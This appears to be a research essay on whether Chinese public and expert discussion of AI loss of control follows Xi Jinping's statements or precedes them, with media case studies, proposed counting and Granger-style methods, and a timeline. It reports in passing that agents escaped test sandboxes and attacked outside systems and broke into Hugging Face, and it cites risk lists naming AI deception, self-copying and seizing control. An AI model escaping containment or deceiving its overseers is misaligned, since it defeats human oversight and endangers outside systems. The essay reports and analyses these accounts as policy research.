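Articles often both repeat the official line and argue about the risk. On 24 July 2026, the overseas edition of the People's Daily used one of Xi's questions from the week before as a headline: "When technology challenges ethics, how can governance keep up?" In the column below it, the reporter Wang Meihua wrote about a more personal concern, what people lose if AI thinks for them.

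Wang worried about students who hand in homework written by AI. She compared taking conclusions from a chatbot to eating food that others have already chewed, which may be nourishing but builds no strength. This is a disputable claim about how people learn. It concerns control in the broad sense that includes people's own judgement, and Xi's question gave her an occasion to raise it.

Two days after Xi's speech, in an interview with the Shanghai news site The Paper, Zhou Bowen praised the leadership's "rare" long-term consistency in balancing development and security, and contrasted it with the changing policies of American parties. He also compared AI to a tiger cub, as Hinton had in 2025, and warned that it might turn on people. A reader who looked only for official phrases would classify the whole interview as praise.

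The opening praise probably helps both writer and editor. If a superior objects, they can point to it and say that the rest carries out policy, much as the 2021 expert committee did when it wrote a right to switch off AI into its norms. But opening this way may also limit the argument. Zhou compared AI development to climbing a mountain, where each step has to be secure, and added that climbers cannot stand still for the sake of safety. The comparison leaves out that climbers sometimes do stop or turn back.

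### Liu Shengyu's post and the replies

On 13 or 14 September 2026, just after Amodei called for a slowdown, the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu published a post titled *I Have to Bury My Talent in Yesterday*. Yang (2026) reported in *DeepSeek 刘胜与 《我不得不把才华埋葬在昨天》文章引热议* that the post received more than 100,000 views on WeChat and reached the top of Zhihu's list of popular topics.

Liu, who had no official line to repeat, explained that the better he writes the code that runs on DeepSeek's chips, the faster its models train and improve, and the sooner they can replace him. He expected society to move towards either communism or a world in which a few technology companies control the best AI. He called the second outcome *Cyberpunk 2077*, after the video game.

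He broke off after writing only that communism would free production and raise living standards, "worried this won't clear the censors" (Irene Zhang's translation). The aside may have been partly a joke, but at face value it suggests he thought communism was a riskier subject to write about than people destroying themselves.

Liu's supporters on Zhihu and Xiaohongshu went further than calling Amodei alarmist. In the examples Irene Zhang quoted, commenters praised DeepSeek's "inclusive vision" and called Anthropic "techno-fascist" and "barely human". These claims were open to dispute, but they were about Anthropic's motives. None of the quoted replies addressed Amodei's fear that a group of AI agents could take over the internet. An unrestrained online argument can therefore include less discussion of the risk than a dull article in a university journal.

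Journalists also presented Liu's post as more combative than he intended. Zimubang's technology column *“我希望革我自己命的人是我自己”，DeepSeek工程师拥抱AI加速恐惧* described it as an attack on the American "consensus" for slowing down. The column argued that slowing down protects the leader and is suicide for those trying to catch up. On the evening of 15 September Liu wrote that he had meant to say goodbye to work he loved, not to contrast DeepSeek with Anthropic. He stressed that the views were his own, not his employer's.

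Irene Zhang thinks the anger comes from disappointment. Many Chinese technologists believed their American colleagues shared their hopes for technology, and they have now discovered that some Americans see themselves as fighting a new Cold War. She says political analysts in Beijing look for the commercial or strategic motive behind an American statement and underestimate how sincerely people like Amodei believe what they say.

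Not every American warning drew mockery. On 10 September Guangming Online, the website of a party newspaper, carried a *Global Times* report about three Anthropic researchers who feared that out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade. In Cowhig's translation, the report calls their concerns "chilling" and notes that they did not consider the danger imminent. Two days later Amodei gave a similar warning and also asked for restrictions on China's access to chips.

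### Does official "safety" mean political security?

Writing for the China Media Project in July 2025, Alex Colville disputed the idea that Chinese and Western views of AI safety were converging. He said Matt Sheehan, Scott Singer and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had encouraged this idea. Clark had written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us."

Singer's evidence included the voluntary safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies made in December 2024. Colville pointed out that ten of these companies had also contributed to the CAC standards whose list of risks begins with violations of "core socialist values". Work on the standards had begun by February 2024, so the companies would have known about them when they signed the commitments. Colville concluded that when Chinese companies promise AI *anquan*, they probably mean a party-led system that puts political security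 first.

He tested the result by asking three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from DeepSeek and Zhipu recommended none and praised the government's work. Alibaba's model recommended some and added official language about national unity. When asked about Taiwan's democratisation, Zhipu's model answered that there was no such thing, although the company often sends people to international meetings on AI safety.

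Colville considered this dangerous in itself, because AI that helps a government manipulate what people know is one of the catastrophes that safety researchers fear. *The party's AI*, a 2025 report by Ryan, Allen and colleagues for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, similarly discusses Chinese AI safety as a form of political control. *Guided Intelligence*, by Colville, Yang and colleagues, also includes "international signaling on AI safety" among the ways China carries out its AI strategy.

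The best answer to Colville is that a government can censor chatbots and also fear losing control of AI. The standards he cites and his chatbot test are good evidence of what companies must do before they launch a product, but they don't cover everything that worries officials. The Chinese Communist Party also has its own reason to fear AI that nobody controls, because it allows no rival source of power.

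The CAC has since supplied some evidence for this answer. On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, a deputy head of its cybersecurity bureau, listed five kinds of AI risk at a press conference. The second was "extreme loss-of-control risk", according to CCTV News' *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026). She described agents that had escaped isolated test environments during safety evaluations and attacked real outside systems. The fourth risk included illegal and harmful content, and the fifth included the spread of foreign values through training data. An official of the agency that censors chatbots therefore treated loss of control as separate from these content problems and explained how it had happened, though she did not name any company or propose any burdensome measures.

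The discussion is also not only a performance for foreigners. Most of the remarks by Huang, Zhou and Zhang Bo collected in *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* are in Chinese. Many come from speeches to Chinese audiences that nobody promoted abroad, so the remarks were poorly suited to misleading foreign governments.

Colville's case remains strong on enforcement, because the CAC can keep a chatbot off the market if its answer about Taiwan departs from the official line, while TC260's warnings about deceptive models are not binding.

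## Did discussion follow leadership statements or come before them?

Six weeks after Xi's speech in Shanghai, Wang Lihong of the CAC put loss of control second on her list of AI risks. AI agents had broken out of test environments that summer, and TC260, which works under the CAC's guidance, had warned of uncontrollable AI since 2024. Wang may have been following Xi, anticipating the leadership's position or responding to the same developments he was, so the order of the two statements is only weak evidence that his speech prompted her remark.

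### What each explanation predicts

With many statements and articles to compare, the explanations predict different patterns.

| | Cue-following | Anticipation | Common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Discussion grows in the days or weeks after a leadership statement | Discussion grows for months or years before the statement | Discussion and statements both follow a new model or a foreign warning |
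| Vocabulary | Writers copy the leaders' phrases | Leaders use phrases that experts wrote | Both borrow terms from the event or from foreign texts |
| Speakers | Officials and editors who had been silent | Scientists and scholars who advise the government | Anyone who follows technology news, including companies and internet users |
| Outlets | Party newspapers, then papers that reprint them | Journals, conferences and committee documents | Technology sites and foreign news pages |

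Shared wording is often the clearest evidence, because two people rarely choose the same unusual phrase by accident. Xi's 2023 initiative, for example, repeated the expert committee's clause on human control. Leaders' wording has also reappeared in later documents, as when the Five-Year Plan of March 2026 echoed Xi's remarks of April 2025. The government's annual work report that month was the first to call for "improving AI governance", according to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*.

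But wording can mislead when a phrase is older than the news coverage suggests. The businessman Zhou Hongyi was probably repeating party language when he replied to the pause letter that not developing is the greatest insecurity. The 2023 coverage makes the line look like his own, but Sheehan describes an almost identical sentence as a long-standing party phrase that scholars and policy advisers often invoke.

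The explanations can also be true of different groups at the same time. A foreign model might alarm Chinese scientists who advise a ministry. Xi might then use the ministry's phrase, and newspapers might print it. Gao Wen's warnings show how hard these steps are to separate. He published his argument about catastrophic AI in an engineering journal in 2021. According to Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), in November and December 2023 he wrote about the "extinction of humanity" in two newspapers, one under the Central Party School and one under the party's propaganda department.

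Gao's argument thus preceded Xi's October 2023 initiative by two years, but it did not appear in those party newspapers until weeks after the initiative. It looks as though the journal article anticipated the initiative and the newspapers took their cue from it. However, ChatGPT was released between the journal and newspaper publications, and the editors might have run the argument because of that rather than Xi's initiative.

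### How ideas reach the leadership

The fullest account of anticipation comes from Sheehan (2023), in *China’s AI Regulations and How They Get Made*. He describes Chinese policy as passing through a funnel with four layers:

- Something changes in the world, such as a new technology or business, and creates a problem.
- Xi's priorities and party ideology determine whether it counts as a problem and which answers are acceptable.
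- In the "world of ideas", scholars, scientists, journalists and companies argue about what to do.
- Ministries and party bodies compete to turn some of these ideas into rules.

Sheehan thinks ideas move back and forth between the layers of the funnel, and that most of the work on AI rules up to 2023 happened in the last two.

His main example is the regulation of recommendation algorithms, the programs that choose what people see in an app. In 2017 the party became alarmed that ByteDance's news apps were setting the public agenda in its place. In December 2020 a Central Committee document called for measures on these algorithms. Meanwhile, academics and journalists had documented how delivery companies' algorithms pushed their drivers into dangerous work. The CAC's final rules, issued in December 2021, addressed both the party's worry about news and the drivers' schedules.

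Companies can also introduce terms that the government adopts. Tencent disliked the word "deepfakes" and promoted the more neutral "deep synthesis", which the government used in the title of its 2022 rules. The next year, the CAC's draft rules on generative AI required chatbots' answers to be "true and accurate", which was probably impossible. Scholars and companies debated the draft in public, and the final version was much less restrictive. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* mentions an interview in which Zhang Linghan, who led one of the expert drafts of an AI law, discusses how experts shaped those changes.

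Sheehan also found that the CAC took its own concerns to the Central Committee, got approval and then drafted the rules itself. A leadership statement can therefore come in the middle of a process that a ministry began. As of 2023, he saw no sign that Xi was managing AI rules in detail. Xi set a direction, for example by asking for "controllable" AI in 2018, and nobody would propose a policy that contradicted him.

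Within those limits, Sheehan considered the debate on AI regulation unusually lively and open. He suggested that the subject was technical and new, so ministries had not yet built up interests to defend. This openness is also evidence against the idea that AI risk could not be discussed until Xi raised it.

In his 2024 essay, Sheehan wrote that concern about loss of control took a similar path, from elite scientists to a ministry's committee and then to the leadership. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also states that catastrophic risk entered Chinese policy through non-binding documents, where advisers have the most freedom over the text.

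However, Sheehan started with finished regulations and traced their contents back to earlier writers. Almost any phrase that was adopted will have some earlier source, and this method misses ideas that were never adopted. Chinese scientists also asked for a third of AI research money to go to safety, for developers to prove that their systems cannot cross red lines, and for a ban on superintelligence. No known leadership statement has adopted any of these proposals. If leaders adopt only proposals that require little of them, experts may influence their wording much more than their decisions.

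The algorithm case isn't purely one of anticipation either, since it began with the party's own alarm. Sheehan's 2023 account covers how ministries write binding rules, mostly on online content, and Xi's speechwriters may work quite differently.

### How to count discussion

Tracing phrases shows who wrote something first. It cannot show whether more people discussed loss of control after Xi mentioned it, which requires a count of articles or posts over time. A researcher could make one in four steps:

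1. Choose a fixed set of outlets, for example the *People's Daily*, *Science and Technology Daily*, *Wenhui Bao* and two commercial news sites, and keep the same set throughout.
2. Find every article in which 失控 (*shikong*, "loss of control") appears within 30 characters of 人工智能 ("artificial intelligence"), "AI" or 大模型 ("large model").
3. Read a random sample and note how many use the word in its full sense, rather than for a faulty chatbot or a runaway car.
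4. Divide by the number of articles about AI, so that a boom in AI news does not look like growing concern.

The result for each week is

$$y_t = 1000 \times \frac{p_t \, m_t}{n_t}$$

Here $y_t$ is the amount of discussion in week $t$, $m_t$ is the number of matching articles, $p_t$ is the share of sampled matches that use the full sense, and $n_t$ is the number of articles about AI in the same outlets. In a hypothetical week with 2,000 AI articles and 40 matches, if 60% of the sampled matches use the full sense, $y_t$ is 12 articles per thousand.

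The reading step matters because keyword searches can return many irrelevant articles. For *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) searched 12 English-language news outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East for "AI" or "artificial intelligence". Only 8,924 of the 48,201 articles returned were really about AI, and the others included stories about Air India.

The choice of outlets also affects what the count means. Lingua Sinica, a publication on Chinese media, describes Xi's constant presence in the *People's Daily* as repetition and signalling, which makes the newspaper better suited to tracking official attention than debate. Even official attention can vary for mundane reasons. When the newspaper's figures for Xi fell, Lingua Sinica suggested that he might simply have made fewer foreign trips in 2025.

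### Comparing the weeks before and after a statement

The simplest test compares discussion before and after a leadership statement. A conference or a new model may increase all AI news in the same weeks, so the researcher also needs a control topic, one that gets the same general boost but that the leader did not mention. AI and copyright might serve. The calculation is

$$D = (A_1 - A_0) - (B_1 - B_0)$$

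where $A_0$ and $A_1$ are the average weekly numbers of articles on loss of control before and after the statement, $B_0$ and $B_1$ are the same averages for the control topic, and $D$ is the estimated effect.

All the numbers in this example are invented:

| Invented weekly average | Four weeks before | Four weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| AI and loss of control | 10 | 34 |
| AI and copyright | 20 | 32 |

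Articles on loss of control rise by 24 a week and those on copyright by 12, so $D$ is 12. This assumes that a general boost adds the same number of articles to both topics. If it instead multiplies both by the same factor, articles on loss of control would have risen by 60% without the statement, as those on copyright did, to 16 a week, and the effect is 18. The researcher should choose between these assumptions before seeing the results.

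Suppose also that the four weekly counts before the statement were 4, 8, 12 and 16. Discussion was already growing by four articles a week, and at that pace the later average would have been 26. The statement then accounts for at most 8 extra articles a week, and the earlier growth looks more like the result of anticipation or a common cause.

Finally, suppose readers find that one of the 10 earlier articles only repeated official phrases, compared with 22 of the 34 later ones. Articles containing an argument rose by a third, from 9 to 12, which is less than the growth in copyright articles. In this example, the leader's statement more than tripled the coverage without detectably increasing argument.

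### Using past discussion to predict later discussion

A regression can use the whole period and include several causes together. It estimates how well past events predict this week's discussion:

$$y_t = c + \sum_{i=1}^{p} a_i\, y_{t-i} + \sum_{j=1}^{q} b_j\, s_{t-j} + \sum_{k=0}^{r} d_k\, f_{t-k} + e_t$$

- $y_t$ is discussion in week $t$, and $y_{t-i}$ is discussion $i$ weeks earlier.
- $s_{t-j}$ is 1 if there was a leadership statement $j$ weeks earlier and 0 if not.
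- $f_{t-k}$ is 1 if there was a major outside event, such as a foreign warning or a new model, $k$ weeks earlier and 0 if not.
- $a_i$, $b_j$ and $d_k$ measure how strongly each of these predicts discussion.
- $p$, $q$ and $r$ are the numbers of past weeks that the researcher includes.
- $c$ is a constant, and $e_t$ is whatever the equation fails to predict.

If the $b_j$ are clearly above zero, statements help predict later discussion even after accounting for earlier discussion and outside events, which supports cue-following. If the $d_k$ are large, outside events help predict discussion, but they are a common cause only if they also predict leadership statements.

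To test anticipation, the researcher reverses the equation:

$$s_t = c' + \sum_{i=1}^{p} a'_i\, s_{t-i} + \sum_{j=1}^{q} b'_j\, y_{t-j} + \sum_{k=0}^{r} d'_k\, f_{t-k} + e'_t$$

The primed letters have the same roles as before. The $b'_j$ should be positive if there was anticipation, and the $d'_k$ should be positive if there was a common cause. The number of past weeks, $q$, has to be large here, because party staff may spend months preparing a Politburo session or a Central Committee decision.

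Economists say that one series "Granger-causes" another if its past values improve predictions of the other. *Framing and Agenda-setting in Russian News* (2018) applied a simpler version of this test to monthly data for 2003–2016, and found that movements in the Russian stock market helped predict how much Russian news covered the United States. Because the test only measures prediction, it can make preparation for a statement look like influence on it. For example, the *People's Daily* article that appeared three days before Xi's Shanghai speech would count as leading the speech, although the editors may have known what was coming.

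The method also often finds influence in both directions. *Who is driving the conversation?* (2024) applied it to the Twitter activity of British MPs and journalists. On Covid-19, journalists' activity predicted MPs' activity. On Ukraine, Brexit and the cost of living, each group's activity predicted the other's.

An even more basic problem in the Chinese case is that leaders made only about eight relevant statements in the 170 weeks from April 2023 to July 2026. A model designed for yes-or-no outcomes would suit the reversed equation better, but no model would be very informative with eight cases.

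### What could distort the results

Censorship can make discussion appear to grow when it hasn't. Suppose 100 people post about loss of control before a speech and 100 post after it, and censors remove half the posts made before the speech but only a tenth of those made after. Someone who searches the site later will find 50 posts from before the speech and 90 from after it. The increase reflects greater official tolerance, since people posted the same amount. Researchers can avoid this error by saving posts as they appear, but they cannot do this for past years.

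Another difficulty is that some experts in the count also work on official documents. Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory chairs TC260's working group on AI safety. At the group's first meeting, on 31 March 2026, he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China. In June he criticised Chinese companies' safety practices in the CAC's magazine, and in September TC260 released the third version of its framework. A database would count an expert's article followed by an official document as anticipation, even if Zhou had contributed to both.

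A weekly count also cannot separate the effects of events that happened so close together. On 8 July 2026 Xi told the country's scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword", according to Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026). Concordia AI published its annual report on Chinese AI safety on 14 July. Xi spoke at the Shanghai conference on 17 July, Moonshot released Kimi K3 during the conference, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face the same month.

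The sequence began before Xi named loss of control in July. In May, ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* credited Anthropic's Mythos model with returning AI safety to the US–China agenda, so a foreign model had put the subject before both governments two months earlier. This fits Xiaomeng Lu's view that advances in models, Chinese ones in her account, changed the leaders' minds.

The answer also depends on who counts as a leader. Premier Li Qiang called human control a red line at Davos in January 2024, a month before TC260 first listed deception and self-copying as long-term risks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that another of the party's top seven officials warned of unrestrained AI competition at Davos a year later. A list limited to statements by Xi, the Politburo and the Central Committee omits both speeches. Adding them would put several expert and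 committee texts after a leadership statement instead of before one.

The meaning of "loss of control" also changes over time. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026) found no established definition of AI loss of control in Chinese writing, where the term generally means any failure to achieve whatever counts as control. Four months later, government guidelines on agents introduced "operational loss of control", which may include ordinary errors. The share of matches that use the term in its full sense could fall while the total number of matches rises, so a researcher has to measure that share again for each period.

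The word *anquan* is even less suitable for counting. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) mapped which words appear near it in Chinese policy texts and concluded that the usual distinction between technical safety and national security disappears in those texts.

A large number of articles may also contain little debate. On 17 August 2026, the *People's Daily* ran a pair of front-page columns praising Chinese AI policy, one for its benefits at home and the other for its benefits to the world, according to the China Media Project. Counting mentions of loss of control can also overstate alarm, because some of the texts argue for less concern. A major state-affiliated think tank discussed loss of control over general AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely soon, according to AI Safety in China.

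### What the existing data show

No published study appears to test whether Chinese discussion of AI loss of control follows leadership statements or comes before them. The available figures come from work done for other purposes.

Concordia AI's counts of technical papers come closest to a continuous series. They include only papers and preprints with substantial Chinese authorship that deal with large models or AI for scientific research. The counts averaged six a month from about April to October 2023 and nearly 15 a month over the following half-year. Concordia AI's later review counted about 18 a month for 2024 and showed no jump after the plenum.

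If both editions counted the same way, these averages fit a sharp rise around the turn of 2024, two or three months after Xi's initiative and the Bletchley summit. That timing could support the view that researchers followed leadership cues, but they could also have been responding, with some delay, to ChatGPT and the many models released after it. The counts do not measure what share of all Chinese papers on large models dealt with safety, and they include work on watermarks and fake images, which has little to do with loss of control. They also end before Xi's statements of 2025 and 2026.

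Zhu found that journal articles on AI ethics surged in 2020, the year after the science ministry's committee issued its governance principles. This is some evidence that academics follow official cues, although the principles came from a ministry's experts and not from the top leadership.

Studies of the media have found that public discussion of AI often resembles official coverage. Zeng, Chang and Schäfer (2020), in *Contested Chinese Dreams of AI?*, compared 140,000 articles from 2015–2018 on WeChat and *People's Daily* Online. They found the two similarly enthusiastic about AI, though they had expected WeChat to challenge the official view. The resemblance could mean that WeChat writers followed official cues, but it could also have a common cause, since technology companies and government agencies dominated both platforms and had reason to promote AI.

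Weibo users seem to have been more independent. Zhang's *Affective counterpublics under constraint* (2025) studied 20,037 posts on AI ethics from August 2023 to January 2025, a period that included new regulations and the release of DeepSeek's R1. Institutions mostly wrote about complying with rules, while ordinary users expressed a range of emotions and often used satire. An official statement could therefore change what institutions publish without changing much of what individuals write.

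Foreign technology attracts attention by itself. Tian, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Last Week with ChatGPT*, found that Weibo users discussed ChatGPT 16 times as much each month as Baidu's rival chatbot, although ChatGPT was hard to use in China. Most users were neutral, and attitudes became more positive as the technology improved. The study supports the idea that new technology could have prompted both leaders and the public to talk about AI in general, but not specifically about its dangers.

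China's official English-language coverage of AI was also less negative than American coverage. Piper and Pearman estimated that 33.1% of North American articles about AI from January 2022 to September 2024 were negative, compared with 12.8–14.7% in the other three regions. They found a similar gap in news on other subjects, so the milder tone of Chinese articles is weak evidence that editors were avoiding AI risk in particular. They did not compare coverage before and after leadership statements.

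Opinion surveys do not measure change well here because their respondents and questions differed. Zeng Yi's survey of April 2023 was about the pause letter. In March 2024 The Paper, a state-backed news site, found that 63% of its respondents agreed that AI's continued development might lead to loss of control. More than two-thirds of the respondents were under 35, and Concordia AI noted that the meaning of "loss of control" was unclear. The Paper's survey came four months before the plenum and more than two years before Xi used the term about AI. Many respondents were therefore willing to express the worry without his lead.

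By contrast, more than 85% of Chinese respondents considered AI more beneficial than harmful in Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, cited in Asterisk's *China’s Last Bus*. The two results are compatible, since a person can expect AI to be useful and still think people might lose control of it. *China’s Last Bus* also warns that optimism and fear can look identical from the outside in a population that remembers the mass layoffs of the 1990s.

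Researchers have already applied the methods this question requires to other Chinese subjects. *Setting the agenda on air pollution* applied Granger tests to 1,147 items from four traditional news outlets and 4,045 from Weibo between 2011 and 2015. *Agenda Setting between the Public and Government on Weibo* (Yu, 2023) did the same with 1,717 posts by the public and the city government during Shanghai's 2022 lockdown. *Affective agenda dynamics on social media* found that in the first six months of Covid-19, the emotions in government posts influenced those in media posts, which in turn affected the public's. That result is consistent with the public following official cues, but it comes from a national emergency in which people depended on the government for instructions, and loss of control of AI has not yet put anyone in China in that position.

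### First uses, 2014–2026

Without a good count, the best evidence of order is the dates on which different groups first raised the subject. This evidence is somewhat biased towards the view that discussion came before leadership statements, because cue-following mainly involves the many people who speak after a leader does, and a list of first uses leaves them out. The dates come from the earliest known examples, so a newly found article could change a row.

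| Date | Who | What was new | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2014 | State media | *Science and Technology Daily* asks whether Hawking is right about AI | Common cause: a foreign warning |
| April 2015 | Expert | Jiang Xiaoyuan uses *shikong* in its full sense in *Wenhui Bao* | Common cause, weakly: foreign science fiction gave him the occasion |
| October 2018 | Politburo and Xi | AI should be "secure, reliable, and controllable" | None clearly: the words came from the 2017 plan and probably meant national security |
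| 2021 | Experts | Gao Wen and colleagues warn of catastrophe from self-improving AI | Anticipation, because Gao advised the government; the argument itself was foreign |
| September 2021 | Ministry's expert committee | AI must stay "always under human control" | Anticipation, though "controllable" was already official |
| 3 April 2023 | State media | *China Daily* prints a call for a pause to keep AI from becoming uncontrollable | Common cause: the pause letter |
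| 28 April 2023 | Politburo | General AI needs "risk prevention" | Common cause: ChatGPT |
| October 2023 | Xi | AI must stay "always under human control" | Anticipation in wording; common cause in timing |
| February 2024 | Standards body | TC260 lists deception and self-copying as long-term risks | Common cause or cue-following: after ChatGPT, Bletchley and Xi's initiative |
| July 2024 | Central Committee | China needs a system to oversee AI *anquan* | Anticipation, weakly: scientists had asked for oversight, but the risks are unclear |
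| September 2024 | Standards body | TC260 describes AI trying to seize control from people | Anticipation in content; cue-following in presenting it as Xi's policy |
| April 2025 | Politburo and Xi | AI brings "unprecedented" risks and needs early warning | Common cause: rapid progress, including R1; perhaps some anticipation |
| September 2025 | Standards body | TC260 makes preventing loss of control a principle | Anticipation: ten months before Xi |
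| January 2026, published in May | Xi, at a Politburo session | Officials should prepare for technology getting out of control | Anticipation, weakly: he was discussing many technologies |
| July 2026 | Xi | People must improve measures against loss of control of AI | Anticipation in wording; common cause in timing |
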